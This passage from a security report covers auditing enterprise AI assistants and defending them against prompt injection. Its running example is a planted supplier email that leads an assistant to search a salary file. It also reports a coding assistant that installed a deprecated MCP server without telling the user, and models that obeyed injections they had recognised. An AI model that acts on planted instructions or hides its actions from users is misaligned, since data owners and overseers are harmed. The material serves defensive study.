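The playbook states that the audit log doesn't hold the full text of prompts and responses. *Investigating M365 Copilot Activity with Sentinel & Defender XDR* (Lepakshi, 2025), a Microsoft post, mentions prompt content among the logged data but later warns that investigators won't see the prompt or response in the table they search. A company should plan on the table not containing either.

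Soto, in *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, gives two reasons for leaving the text out. Prompts can contain private information that the many administrators with access to a general log should not read. And if the log included prompts, an attacker who took over one of those administrators' accounts would get a large collection of company secrets. Soto compares this with email, where the audit log also omits the subject line and body. His explanation is sensible, but it is an outsider's, since he works for Splunk, which sells log-analysis software.

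The text exists elsewhere, and investigators with the right permissions can retrieve it through Microsoft Purview's eDiscovery tool, which companies use to collect evidence for legal cases, or through Purview's separate Activity Explorer. In the payroll case, the audit record would show that the salary file and the suppliers' emails appeared together. The investigator would then request the conversation to see that the employee had never asked about pay. That request may need someone else's approval, and an automatic rule that reads only the audit log can't make it.

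Keeping detailed records also creates a legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* cites the law firm Redgrave's point that if a record shows Copilot consulted a file, the other side in a lawsuit could ask for that file, even if Copilot opened it only briefly while searching.

### When the log left out the file

If an early Copilot record doesn't mention a salary file, Copilot may still have opened it. *Better Copilot Audit Records and Copilot Chat Appears in Classic Outlook* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2024) reports that the AccessedResources field was empty in early records and that Microsoft began filling it around May 2024.

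Even after that, some reads went unrecorded. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio was testing a product that relied on the audit log when he noticed that the log sometimes omitted files Copilot had summarized. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* explains that this depended on how the user worded the request, so an employee could cause it deliberately or by accident.

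Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft, which told him a full fix would be out on 17 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but said it had no plans to tell customers. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same problem about a year earlier. After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros repeated the test, and the log named the files.

A file's absence from Copilot records dated before 18 August 2025 is therefore only weak evidence that Copilot didn't read it. Searching SharePoint's ordinary file-access events won't reveal the missing reads, because Copilot's reads are logged as Copilot interactions, not as files the user opened. Korman thinks that design is correct, since the user didn't open the file directly.

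Korman found the flaw because he knew what Copilot had read and could compare that with the log. A security team could run the same kind of check after each major update by requesting a test file in a few different wordings. This would take a few minutes and test the log that the rest of the investigation depends on.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Companies that use an assistant from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can log some of its activity in Microsoft Purview if an administrator turns on a paid feature. Microsoft charges by the number of records and keeps them for 180 days. Some records come from assistants that the customer has registered in its Microsoft environment, and others come from monitoring browsers or network traffic.

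What Microsoft's systems can record depends on the connector. A live call reaches SharePoint, which can record it. With a synced connector, the search runs on the provider's copy of the data, so the provider's log may be the only one that shows a search for "salary". That log may also be the only record of what the assistant does next on the provider's servers, as in ShadowLeak.

In May 2026, Microsoft compared how Copilot and three competitors handled SharePoint files by asking each to summarize a particular file under different conditions. Three of the comparisons matter for an investigator:

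| Condition | Copilot | ChatGPT Enterprise | Gemini Enterprise | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User has lost access since the last sync | Microsoft says it enforces the change | Synced connector may still allow access | Synced connector may still allow access | No synced connector mentioned |
| Labelled file under a policy that blocks Copilot | Blocked | Read | Read | Read |
| User is outside the groups allowed on a restricted site | Refused | No access | No access | Gave a short summary based on search metadata |

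The out-of-date permissions in the first row can make an unauthorized read look legitimate. If the employee leaves the payroll team on Tuesday morning and SharePoint removes her access to the salary file at once, a copied index that last synced on Monday night may still release the file to her assistant. The provider would log this as a permitted lookup, and there would be no entry for it in SharePoint's log. An investigator would need to know when the index last synced to spot the error.

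Microsoft presents this as a weakness of its competitors' products, but its own synced connectors also check for changes only periodically, so they can have delays too. The comparison of the four assistants covers only SharePoint, where Copilot has the advantage of running inside Microsoft's own system.

The blocked file is a slightly unfair test because the policy was for Copilot, and there was little reason to expect the other assistants to follow it. Still, an investigator would find different records. When Copilot blocks an attempt, the record can include the policy name and a failed status, while the same request through another assistant would appear as a successful read with no policy attached. Claude's summary from metadata is harder to trace because Claude didn't open the file. A search for opened files would find nothing, even though some information about the file reached the user.

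Microsoft recommends that other providers log which files their assistants accessed, which user was responsible and what the provider stored, and that they let customers export those logs. Microsoft has an interest in making competitors look risky, but a buyer could reasonably give the same list to any provider, including Microsoft, before connecting a file store. The buyer should add the search terms and a request identifier to the list, then run the same test-file check as for Copilot.

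### Recording a system the company runs

A company that runs its own assistant can decide what to record. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, organizes the records into traces and spans. A trace covers one request from start to finish. Each span records one step's start and end times, the step that led to it, and any details the developers choose to add. In the payroll example, the mail search and the file search would be two spans in one trace, and the trace identifier would serve the same purpose as R-481.

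This works only if every program along the way passes the identifier on. The changelog for the July revision of MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2026) sets out standard names for the trace fields inside a request. Körbächer (2026) explains in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* that a company can then follow one tool call from the host through the client, the gateway and the server to the services behind it. The revision also deprecates MCP's built-in logging, with OpenTelemetry as the suggested replacement, but the old feature will keep working for at least twelve months.

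The trace fields are a convention, and a client can leave them out or make them up. Missing or invented fields could help reveal a stolen token. If the company's host adds a trace identifier to every call, a file search without one probably came from somewhere else. A thief could invent an identifier, but it wouldn't match anything in the host's records. Someone has to compare the two sets of records to notice the mismatch.

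A gateway can record calls from many assistants in one place, an attractive alternative to collecting logs from each assistant. It records the access token, the tool's name and the time. If it also opens the message body, it captures the search terms and results. Even then, it doesn't receive the employee's original request, so by itself it could produce only the two lookup rows in the payroll example.

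Recording full message bodies creates the same danger that Soto describes for prompts, because the log then holds copies of the data it is meant to protect. Handles are also a risk. Under the July revision, MCP has no sessions, so a server that needs to keep information between calls can give the model a handle, a short string that the model passes back in its next call. Körbächer warns that on a server without authentication, anyone who has the handle can use it. If a log stores handles in full, an intruder who reads it could therefore use them on such a server.

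He says a server that requires authentication should check on every call that the handle belongs to the user presenting it. Failed checks would be well worth recording. A failure could come from a bug in a legitimate program, but it could also come from someone using another user's handle, obtained through prompt injection.

### What the July 2026 revision changed on the network

Before the revision, a gateway had to open and parse the body of each message to learn which tool a client was calling. Körbächer says that in most cases he had seen, companies never wrote rules for this traffic because the rules would have been too resource-intensive and fragile. With the tool's name in a header, ordinary network equipment can log or count the calls. A company could, for example, keep a lightweight record of every call to the file-search tool and inspect message bodies only for that tool.

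A server can also mark certain parameters to be copied into headers. A file-search server might mark the folder name, and the gateway could then record, without opening the request body, that an assistant had searched the payroll folder. Whoever runs the server chooses which parameters to mark, so a dishonest operator can leave out the one that would reveal an attack.

These headers are reliable only under the new version, which requires any server that processes the body to reject a message whose headers don't match its body. Older versions have no such rule, so a gateway should check the version before trusting the tool name, and should either refuse older calls or inspect their bodies. Gateways will see both old and new versions for a while. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) says support for the new version was still rolling out across its products when the standard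 was released.

Headers are encrypted along with the body. A gateway that the client connects to directly can read both, but the revision changes very little for a device that only observes encrypted traffic, because it can't read either one.

The loss of sessions has a limited effect, because under the old version a session identifier could link a client's calls only within one server. The payroll case requires connecting a mail search on one server with a file search on another, which a trace identifier can do if the host sends it.

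Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, is more pessimistic than Körbächer. He argues that the revision moves security work from the protocol to employees' machines and the applications themselves, where network tools can't observe it. He is right that a gateway can no longer approve a session once and let later calls through unchecked. He is also right that a gateway can't detect why the model made a call, but that was true before the revision, and the gateway now has more information about the calls that do pass through it.

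Caching makes changes to tool descriptions harder to investigate. Servers now specify how long a client may reuse a list of tools, and a gateway may share some lists among many clients. If an attacker changes a tool's description, as in Microsoft's invoice example, assistants may keep using a saved copy of the bad version after the server's operator has repaired it. An investigator who reads the current description would then find nothing wrong. It would help to store each version of the description, or at least a hash of it (a short value that changes when the text changes), and to record which version the assistant had in its context at each call.

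### Connectors missing from the company's lists

All of this assumes the company knows which connectors it has. An employee can run an MCP server on her own computer, where the assistant starts it and exchanges messages with it directly. Those messages never cross the network, so a gateway doesn't record them. The server's requests to the mailbox or file store do appear in those systems' logs, probably under the employee's name.

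Sometimes the assistant chooses the server instead of the employee. Glow Labs studied sessions in which AI coding assistants installed or suggested abandoned MCP servers. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports that in 98% of those sessions, the assistant seemed to have supplied the package name from its training data. In one session, the assistant looked the package up, learned that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user. Glow examined only sessions that involved a deprecated server, so the 98% doesn't measure how often assistants supply package names from training data overall.

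Software inventories and dependency scanners miss these MCP servers because the assistant downloads and runs each one with a single command, without installing an application or listing the server in a project file. Security software on the machine detects a familiar program downloading a public package, which looks routine. Glow recommends searching employees' machines for the configuration files that tell assistants which MCP servers to start. The company should then compare the servers in those files with the ones it has approved.

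A server on the approved list may not be running the code the company approved. In one week, the security company Corelight counted over 1,600 connections from MCP servers on an administrator's workstation in its own lab to 11 management systems, including the firewall. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reports that one of the servers ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages over five weeks, although its version number stayed the same. The program that launched it downloaded the latest packages each time it rebuilt the server's environment. Corelight found that 23 of the 35 servers it reviewed had recommended installation methods that could have a similar effect.

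So if a record gives only the server's name and version, an investigator can't tell which code handled the salary file. Corelight dealt with this by installing five servers from fixed package lists and starting them directly. Over two weeks the servers started 457 times, and each server's package list matched the one from the day of installation. But fixed packages don't receive security updates until somebody installs them, and one server already had 40 outdated packages on the day Corelight froze it.

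## Screening retrieved text for hidden instructions

Logs help an investigator after the assistant has read the salary file. The host's first chance to prevent that is to filter the supplier's email after it leaves the mailbox and before it enters the model's context. Some filters return a score, and the host blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Others return a copy without the suspicious sentences. If either kind catches the planted instruction, the model never receives it and so isn't prompted to search for salaries.

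A filter can miss an attack, or it can flag a harmless email, which then goes missing from the summary. A lower threshold catches more attacks and also flags more harmless email. To compare filters fairly, researchers often set each one's threshold t so that it flags 1% of harmless texts, then measure the share of attacks it catches. If s(x) is the score of text x:

false positive rate = P(s(x) > t | x is harmless) = 0.01

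detection rate = P(s(x) > t | x contains an injection)

Even a 1% false positive rate adds up, because an assistant usually reads several items per request. If the filter flags each harmless item independently with probability f, the chance that it flags at least one of n harmless items is 1 − (1 − f)^n. For 14 harmless emails at 1%, that is about 13%.

### AgentDojo and AgentDyn

Most of the figures below come from AgentDojo, a simulated set of accounts in which an assistant carries out tasks while attackers' text sits in some of the data. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, describe its 97 user tasks, which cover banking, travel, the messaging service Slack and general office work. A typical task is to schedule a meeting. The test pairs user tasks with attackers' goals, such as sending out private data, and plants the attacker's text somewhere the assistant is likely to read.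 Afterwards it compares the state of the accounts with the state they should be in. This gives three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the assistant completes when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share it completes when planted text is present.
- The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

Shi and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the assistant carries out every step. An assistant that opened the salary file but didn't send the figures would count as having resisted. So an assistant with an attack success rate of 0% may still have read sensitive data.

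Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo is too easy on defences. Its tasks take 3.49 steps on average, and only 6 of the 97 require the assistant to change its plan. The retrieved material also rarely contains an instruction worth following, so a filter can delete every instruction it finds and lose almost nothing useful. Their benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub software projects and daily life, averaging 7.1 steps. Every task requires the assistant to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. Combining these tasks with attackers' goals gives 560 attack cases.

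Both benchmarks mostly use fixed attack wordings, and developers have probably trained newer models on some of them. Zhao and colleagues found that recent models resist most attacks unaided on tests including AgentDojo, so adding a filter can improve results there only slightly. Li and colleagues also concede that AgentDyn's attacks are relatively weak against the latest models. They designed it mainly to measure how much useful work a defence prevents.

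### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier is usually a small model that has learned from labelled examples to tell injected text from harmless text. Microsoft offers Prompt Shields, and Meta publishes Prompt Guard. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) explains that Prompt Guard 2 was deliberately limited to explicit tricks, such as a phrase telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions, because these are repetitive and fairly easy to recognise. In Meta's private test of English prompts, the larger version caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

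Prompt Guard 2 does worse on the text an assistant reads. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 openly available detectors in October, leaving out closed commercial services. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each AgentDojo task without a language model, so every result was harmless. Liu then planted attacks, replayed the same calls and labeled any result that changed as injected. At a 1% false positive rate, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 69.4% of the attacks on AgentDojo. It caught 57.9% on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, and 10.4% on BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code answers with planted text.

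The detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on BIPIA but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA examples in PIGuard's published training data. The training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in the τ-bench test, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the results carrying those 53 instructions and 55.8% of those carrying the other nine, so training on an attack's wording did not help when the surrounding text differed from the training examples.

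Horizon-Labs' detector performed best on both AgentDojo and τ-bench, catching 82.2% and 100% of attacks respectively, but it caught only 37.7% on BIPIA. It was trained on documents and tool results containing planted instructions. Liu found no overlap between this training data and the attacks in AgentDojo or τ-bench.

False positives were just as uneven. PIGuard gave the harmless tool result "Password updated" a score of 1.00, the highest possible. Another detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless results at its default threshold, enough to interrupt 69.1% of the tasks. This is close to the 71% that the formula above predicts for an average of 3.5 results per task. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of ordinary business emails, so testing it only on prose would not have revealed the problem.

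Detectors that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo generally did so on τ-bench too, but their detection rates on one benchmark poorly predicted their rates on the other. A company can therefore learn a good deal about a detector's false alarms by running it on a few hundred of its own harmless tool results. Liu used Claude to write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper, but the code is public, so others can check it. Liu also chose each threshold on the same harmless data used for scoring, which slightly inflates the detection rates.

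On AgentDyn, where some instructions in the retrieved text are useful, filtering could stop the assistant from completing any tasks. An undefended assistant using GPT-4o completed 53.33% of tasks when there was no attack. With ProtectAI's detector it completed none, and with PIGuard it completed 10%. The attack success rate was also very low with both detectors, but an assistant that can complete few or no tasks is also less likely to carry out an attacker's instructions.

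Prompt Guard 2 did no such damage when there were no attacks, but once attackers had planted text, the assistant completed only 20.80% of its tasks with the filter, compared with 55.52% without it. Li and colleagues explain that whenever the filter detected an injection, it discarded the whole result, including the information the user needed. The filter reduced attack success only from 37.80% to 27.15%. Blocking whole documents also means that anyone who can edit a shared document could make it disappear from colleagues' assistants by adding an obvious attack.

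### Asking a second model

Removing only the attack would avoid that loss. PromptArmor, the method Shi and colleagues propose (not the security company of the same name), uses a general-purpose language model to check whether a tool result contains an injected instruction and, if so, to quote it. Software then searches the result for the quoted words in order, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, deletes the passage, and passes the rest to the assistant.

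With GPT-4.1 in this role, Shi and colleagues report that the method missed 0.13% of injected results on AgentDojo and flagged 0.56% of harmless ones. Attack success fell from 54.53% to 0%, and the assistant completed more of its tasks under attack with the defence than without it. This is surprisingly good, since more than half of attacks succeed against an undefended assistant built on the same model. Detecting instructions is apparently much easier than ignoring them while doing another task. With GPT-3.5, an older model, the method missed 15.74% of injected results and flagged 11.24% of harmless ones.

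Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, couldn't fully reproduce PromptArmor's results. They also object that PromptArmor uses different instructions for different benchmarks, which makes its scores a weaker guide to new settings. Their own method, the Sanitizer, gives a model the user's request and the tool result and asks it for a cleaned version of the result. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, this reduced attack success from 57.69% to 0%. It also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 83.02% to 74.09%, presumably because the model sometimes removed something the assistant needed.

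They take their own perfect score partly as evidence that the benchmarks are too weak. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate was still 16.33% with the Sanitizer in place. They attribute much of that to the scoring, which counts any use of an attacker's tool as a success, even when the tool does something harmless.

Smaller language models are worse at detecting injected instructions. Liu gave two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. At a 1% false positive rate, they detected 57.4% and 55.3% of AgentDojo's attacks, fewer than the best small classifiers did. Liu tried only one wording of the question, and a different one might have improved the results.

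### Keeping only the fields a task needs

Sometimes the assistant needs very little of what a tool returns. For example, it may need only a supplier's email address from a contact record that also contains a postal address and a page of comments, where an attacker could easily hide an instruction. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, January 2026) presents a method that discards the extra text without having to decide whether it is malicious.

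1. When the assistant proposes a call, the method asks the model what data it expects, in what format, and what values would make sense.
2. When the result arrives, the model extracts only the data that fits that description.
3. The assistant receives the extracted values, so a planted paragraph in the comments never reaches it.

This works well for a date or an address, but it doesn't help much with the payroll employee's request, because the assistant needs the whole text of an email to summarize it. For such cases, Yu and colleagues add a second step called CheckTool, which shows the text to the model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If the model does, they treat the text as suspicious and have the model remove the words that prompted the call.

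Using both steps with gpt-oss-120b reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's strongest attack from 26.45% to 0.53%. But the share of tasks the model completed without an attack also fell, from 61.86% to 48.45%. For qwen3-32b, that share fell from 83.51% to 45.36%, which few companies would accept for everyday work.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a swapped value gets through. If a planted sentence gives the attacker's email address as a doctor's, the address has the right format and the assistant makes the call the user wanted, but with the wrong recipient. CheckTool can also miss attacks on data already in the context, because it classifies text as safe if it triggers no tool call. The EchoLeak email needed no further call, because the secret left through an image in the answer.

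### Reading the model's activations

The methods so far screen the text before the main model reads it. Another approach lets the main model read the text and examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. The planted email is already in the context by then, but the model may not yet have proposed the salary search, so the host may still have time to stop it.

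Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five such detectors on two open models. Two of them show the main difference:

- PIShield takes the activations h at the last token of the prompt, from one chosen layer, and computes a weighted sum, w · h + b. Its developers set the weights w and the constant b by training on clean and injected prompts.
- Attention Tracker uses attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier part of the text. It selects the parts of the model whose attention moves from the user's instruction to the planted one during an attack. The less attention the user's instruction gets, the higher the score.

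Gupta and Tembey separated attacks the model obeyed from those it didn't, and compared each group with the same 1,000 harmless prompts. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, PIShield scored 0.898 for failed attacks and 0.637 for successful ones, while Attention Tracker scored 0.691 and 0.949. The second model, from Google's Gemma family, showed the same pattern. An obvious attack is probably easy for PIShield to recognise and for the model to refuse, while a subtler one may be harder to detect and still succeed. A security team needs to detect both failed and successful attacks to learn who is sending them, but to protect sensitive data such as a salary file, it needs to detect the successful ones.

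The two researchers work at Operant AI, a security vendor. They tested one prompt format on two models of similar size. They also replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that succeeded, so differences in wording might explain part of the gap. A company also can't determine from an AUROC of 0.949 how many attacks it would catch at a 1% false positive rate.

A model may recognise an attack and still obey it. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained to tell from a model's activations whether it has just read planted text. Gupta and Tembey report that the detector correctly flagged 634 turns in which a small model had encountered an injection. In 47.0% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but didn't act defensively. When the detector raises an alarm, Dong and colleagues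 therefore start the model's reasoning with a prepared passage, so that it considers the risk before its next call.

All these methods require access to the model's internals. The assistant's provider has it, and so does a company that runs an open model itself, but an ordinary Copilot customer doesn't.

### Detection, false alarms and delay compared

Liu reported the classifier results below, and Meta reported the delays for Prompt Guard 2. The figures for PromptArmor, the Sanitizer and parsing come from their developers. For methods that clean text and have no reported figure for how much they flag, the table gives attack success and completed tasks instead.

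| Method | Model | Benchmark | Effect on attacks | False positives or lost work | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller (2025) | 22-million-parameter classifier | AgentDojo | Caught 60.9% | 1% flagged | 19.3 ms per 512 tokens |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger (2025) | 86-million-parameter classifier | AgentDojo | Caught 69.4% | 1% flagged | 92.4 ms per 512 tokens |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 308-million-parameter classifier | AgentDojo | Caught 82.2% | 1% flagged | One pass of a small classifier |
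| PromptArmor (2025) | GPT-4.1 | AgentDojo | Caught 99.87% | 0.56% flagged | Extra work by a large model for each result |
| Sanitizer (2025) | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | Success fell from 57.69% to 0% | Completed tasks fell from 83.02% to 74.09% | One extra model call for each result |
| Parsing with CheckTool (2026) | gpt-oss-120b | AgentDojo | Success fell from 26.45% to 0.53% | Completed tasks fell from 61.86% to 48.45% | Several extra model calls for each result |
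| Attention Tracker (retested 2026) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2,000 attacks in a single prompt format | AUROC 0.949 for successful attacks, 0.691 for failed ones | No fixed rate | Reads the main model's own computation |

Meta measured its delays on an A100, a powerful data-centre processor. If each of the employee's 14 emails fits into 512 tokens and the host checks them one after another, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model adds about 1.3 seconds and the smaller one about 0.3. Checking them in parallel would be faster. A company that maintains its own index could also screen each document when the crawler copies it, which would avoid delaying requests, but it would have to rescreen everything whenever it updated the filter.

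### Requests in ordinary business text

Business email consists largely of requests. "Please send us the current salary list" is a normal request from the company's payroll accountants, but could be an attack if it comes from a stranger. A filter that scores only the text must give both messages the same score, so if the stranger's message is an attack, the filter will get one of the two wrong at any threshold. More training can't fix this, because the text doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the two cases.

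Developers can choose whether to risk missing attacks or flagging harmless text. Prompt Guard 2 looks for tricks that rarely appear in text from honest sources, which helps explain why it flags so little harmless text and why a politely worded malicious request may get past it. ProtectAI's detector and PIGuard flag far more harmless text, and on AgentDyn they couldn't reliably tell helpful instructions from malicious ones.

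Some false alarms have a simpler cause. Many of the harmless results that Liu's detectors flagged contained no instructions and just had an unfamiliar format. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's results and left only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%. Better training data should help with these errors.

In ambiguous cases, it helps to tell the filter who sent the text and what the user asked for. The Sanitizer and Liu's two guard models receive the user's request, but that doesn't resolve every case. The employee asked for a summary of suppliers' email, and a supplier's request for a document belongs in that summary. The assistant should report the supplier's request without carrying it out, and a filter that deletes it makes the summary worse. It is often easier to judge whether the assistant should search for the salary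 file than whether an email should be allowed to mention it.

### The case for filtering anyway

In tests, attackers who could adapt to a known filter got past many defences that had done well against fixed attacks, so the detection rates above are probably upper limits. Shi and colleagues report that PromptArmor withstood adaptive attacks, but they designed both the defence and the test. Microsoft's classifier missed the EchoLeak email in a real product.

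Defenders reply that most attackers won't go to that trouble. Chennabasappa and colleagues note that novices and automated tools often start with the explicit tricks that Prompt Guard 2 looks for. A filter that takes little compute removes those attempts and makes attackers work harder to get past it. Neither Chennabasappa and colleagues nor Liu proposes relying on a filter alone.

A persistent sender can still get an attack through by trying repeatedly. If a filter catches 82.2% of attacks and a sender tries five different emails, each with an independent chance of getting through, at least one will pass about 62% of the time. But the filter will almost certainly catch at least one of the others, and if the security team blocks the sender after the first alert, the remaining emails never arrive. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker can change addresses, but the calculation shows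 why a filter is much more useful when someone acts on its alerts.

The host can also use a score without blocking anything. It could let a doubtful email into the summary and record the score beside the request identifier to give an investigator a starting point. For the rest of that request, it could require the employee's approval for any search outside her mailbox. A false alarm would mean one extra click for her, so the company could set a lower threshold than it would for deleting email.

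## Checking each connector call against the user's request

Suppose an employee asks for a summary of suppliers' email, and one of the emails contains a request for the salary file. If the model then proposes a search for that file, the host can hold the search and work out what prompted it. The host should let the search run if the employee's request led to it, but block it if only the email did, even if a filter found nothing wrong with the email's wording.

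Researchers have tried three main ways of telling these apart. A second model can judge whether the call helps with the request. The host can repeat the step with the emails' instructions weakened and see whether the assistant proposes the same search. The host can also list the permitted calls before the assistant reads any email. All three checks happen before the file store releases anything, so they can prevent the read.

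### Asking a second model whether the call helps

*The Task Shield* (2024) presents a defence that uses a language model as a judge. The judge first extracts the instructions in the user's request. In the payroll example, the only instruction is to summarize the week's email from suppliers. The judge then checks whether each call the assistant proposes contributes to one of those instructions. The host blocks a search of the file store for "salary" because, unlike a search of the mailbox, it doesn't contribute to the summary.

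This check is easy to understand and to add to an existing assistant, but He and colleagues point out that an attacker can mislead the judge by supplying a reason that makes a call look necessary. If the planted email describes the salary lookup as a step in the company's payment procedure, a judge that reads the email may approve the lookup. *The Task Shield* lists attackers who adapt to the defence and weaker judge models among its limitations. Its experiments covered one benchmark and one family of models.

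Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Task Shield in *AgentSentry*, a paper on a rival defence. They ran it on AgentDojo, the simulated accounts used in many of the filter tests. With GPT-4o, Task Shield cut the average attack success rate over three attack wordings from 26.17% to 4.93%, but it also interfered with 22.68% of harmless tasks.

The defence did worse with GPT-3.5, an older model, when the planted text looked like tool documentation. Attack success fell from 73.57% to 12.14%, but the assistant completed only 11.43% of users' tasks, down from 16.43% with no defence. In the payroll case, the salaries would usually be safe, but the employee usually wouldn't get her summary.

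### Repeating the step with the emails neutralised

Re-running the step tests what caused the search, rather than whether it looks reasonable to a judge. The host keeps the employee's request unchanged but neutralises the emails, removing any instructions to the assistant while keeping the facts. A call is suspect if the model is likely to propose it after reading the real emails but unlikely to after reading the neutralised ones.

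He and colleagues built AttriGuard on this comparison. They write it as

control effect of c = log p(c | H) − log p(c | H⁰)

where c is the proposed call, H is the context as it stands, and H⁰ is the same context with the tool results neutralised. Both contain the employee's request and the calls the assistant has already made.

Suppose the model has a 60% chance of proposing the salary search after reading the real emails and a 1% chance after reading the neutralised ones. The control effect is the natural log of 60, or about 4.1. Fetching the next page of suppliers' emails might have a 90% chance after the real emails and 88% after the neutralised ones, for a control effect of about 0.02. These percentages are invented, but they show why the comparison is useful. Both calls are fairly likely after the model reads the real emails, but only the salary search depends on the instructions in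 them.

A company usually can't get these probabilities from a commercial model. AttriGuard therefore repeats the step once and checks whether the call comes back. In the payroll example it would work like this:

1. The assistant has read the 14 emails and proposes a file search for "salary". The host holds the call.
2. Another model rewrites the emails. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences and commands into reports, so that an instruction to find a file becomes a statement that the text says a file should be found. A stricter setting also weakens any reasons given for doing so.
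3. The host runs the assistant's model again with the employee's request, the same earlier calls and the rewritten emails. Keeping the earlier calls the same prevents the re-run from drifting into a different plan.
4. If the re-run contains no file search, the host blocks the call. If it contains a file search with different search terms, a judge model decides whether the original call is still consistent with the request.
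5. After a block, the assistant receives an empty result and a warning to continue with the user's task.

AttriGuard uses the rewritten emails only for checking, because the rewriting loses details that the assistant needs. Giving the assistant only the rewritten emails and skipping the comparison would take less computation, but when He et al. tried this with GPT-4.1-mini, the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 70.59% to 61.76%.

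In the AttriGuard paper's own tests on AgentDojo, AttriGuard reduced average attack success from 16.89% to 0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15.48% to 0% with Llama 3.3 70B. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 59.78% to 54.35% on Llama but rose from 57.61% to 67.39% on Gemini, perhaps because AttriGuard also includes an instruction to send independent calls together. Under attack, AttriGuard increased the average task time from 11.48 to 32.40 seconds on Gemini and from 14.23 to 41.22 seconds on Llama.

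Long tasks are a problem because every legitimate call has to pass its own re-run. With a hypothetical 3% chance of wrongly blocking each call, a task with 18 calls has about a 42% chance of at least one wrong block. AgentDojo's travel tasks need up to 18 calls, and Llama completed roughly 20% fewer of them with AttriGuard. He et al. suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it.

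MELON, an earlier method, reverses the comparison by hiding the employee's request and keeping the emails. If the model still proposes the salary search, the emails alone were enough to prompt it. But legitimate emails can also be enough to prompt a sensible call. An invoice with a due date might lead a model to propose a payment even without a request, so MELON could flag a payment the user did ask for.

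He and colleagues also tested AttriGuard and other defences against an attacker that knew how each one worked and could see which calls it blocked. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. With Gemini, it succeeded in 81.97% of cases against MELON, 29.51% against PromptArmor, the text-cleaning method, and 6.56% against AttriGuard. With 500 attempts per case, its success rate rose to 90.16% against MELON and stayed the same against AttriGuard. The same team designed AttriGuard and the test, so the gap may be smaller in practice. Still, no attack in these cases had succeeded against MELON before the attacker adapted.

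All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the assistant visit a particular website. A visit can seem like a sensible way to look up more information, so the model may propose it even without the planted text. The model is unlikely to propose the salary search on its own when the employee has asked about suppliers. If she had asked for help with next year's staff budget, it might well propose the search even after reading the neutralised emails.

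### Comparing four versions of the same step

AgentSentry, the defence that Zhang and colleagues propose, runs its comparison after a tool returns something and before the assistant acts on it. It varies both the request and the retrieved text. In one pair of runs the model sees the employee's request. In the other pair, a fixed question replaces the request and asks whether the retrieved text is trying to direct the assistant, and if so, which words do it and what action they call for. AgentSentry then deletes those words and repeats both runs. For the salary search, the four results would probably be:

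| What the model is given | Emails as received | Emails with the quoted instruction deleted |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Proposes the salary search | Carries on with the summary |
| The fixed question | Reports an instruction to find the salary file | Reports nothing |

AgentSentry raises an alarm if the salary search disappears from the top row and the reported instruction disappears from the bottom row. Requiring both should prevent some false alarms, since a harmless call can also disappear between two runs by chance. These trial runs don't carry out any calls.

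A planted instruction may not take effect until several steps later. AgentSentry therefore also tracks how the results change over three successive tool returns and keeps a record of actions called for in earlier retrieved text. After an alarm, it continues from the cleaned text instead of ending the task. In tests on office tasks with Qwen3-Max, this let the assistant complete 92.32% of tasks under attack, compared with 55.36% for a version that stopped at each alarm.

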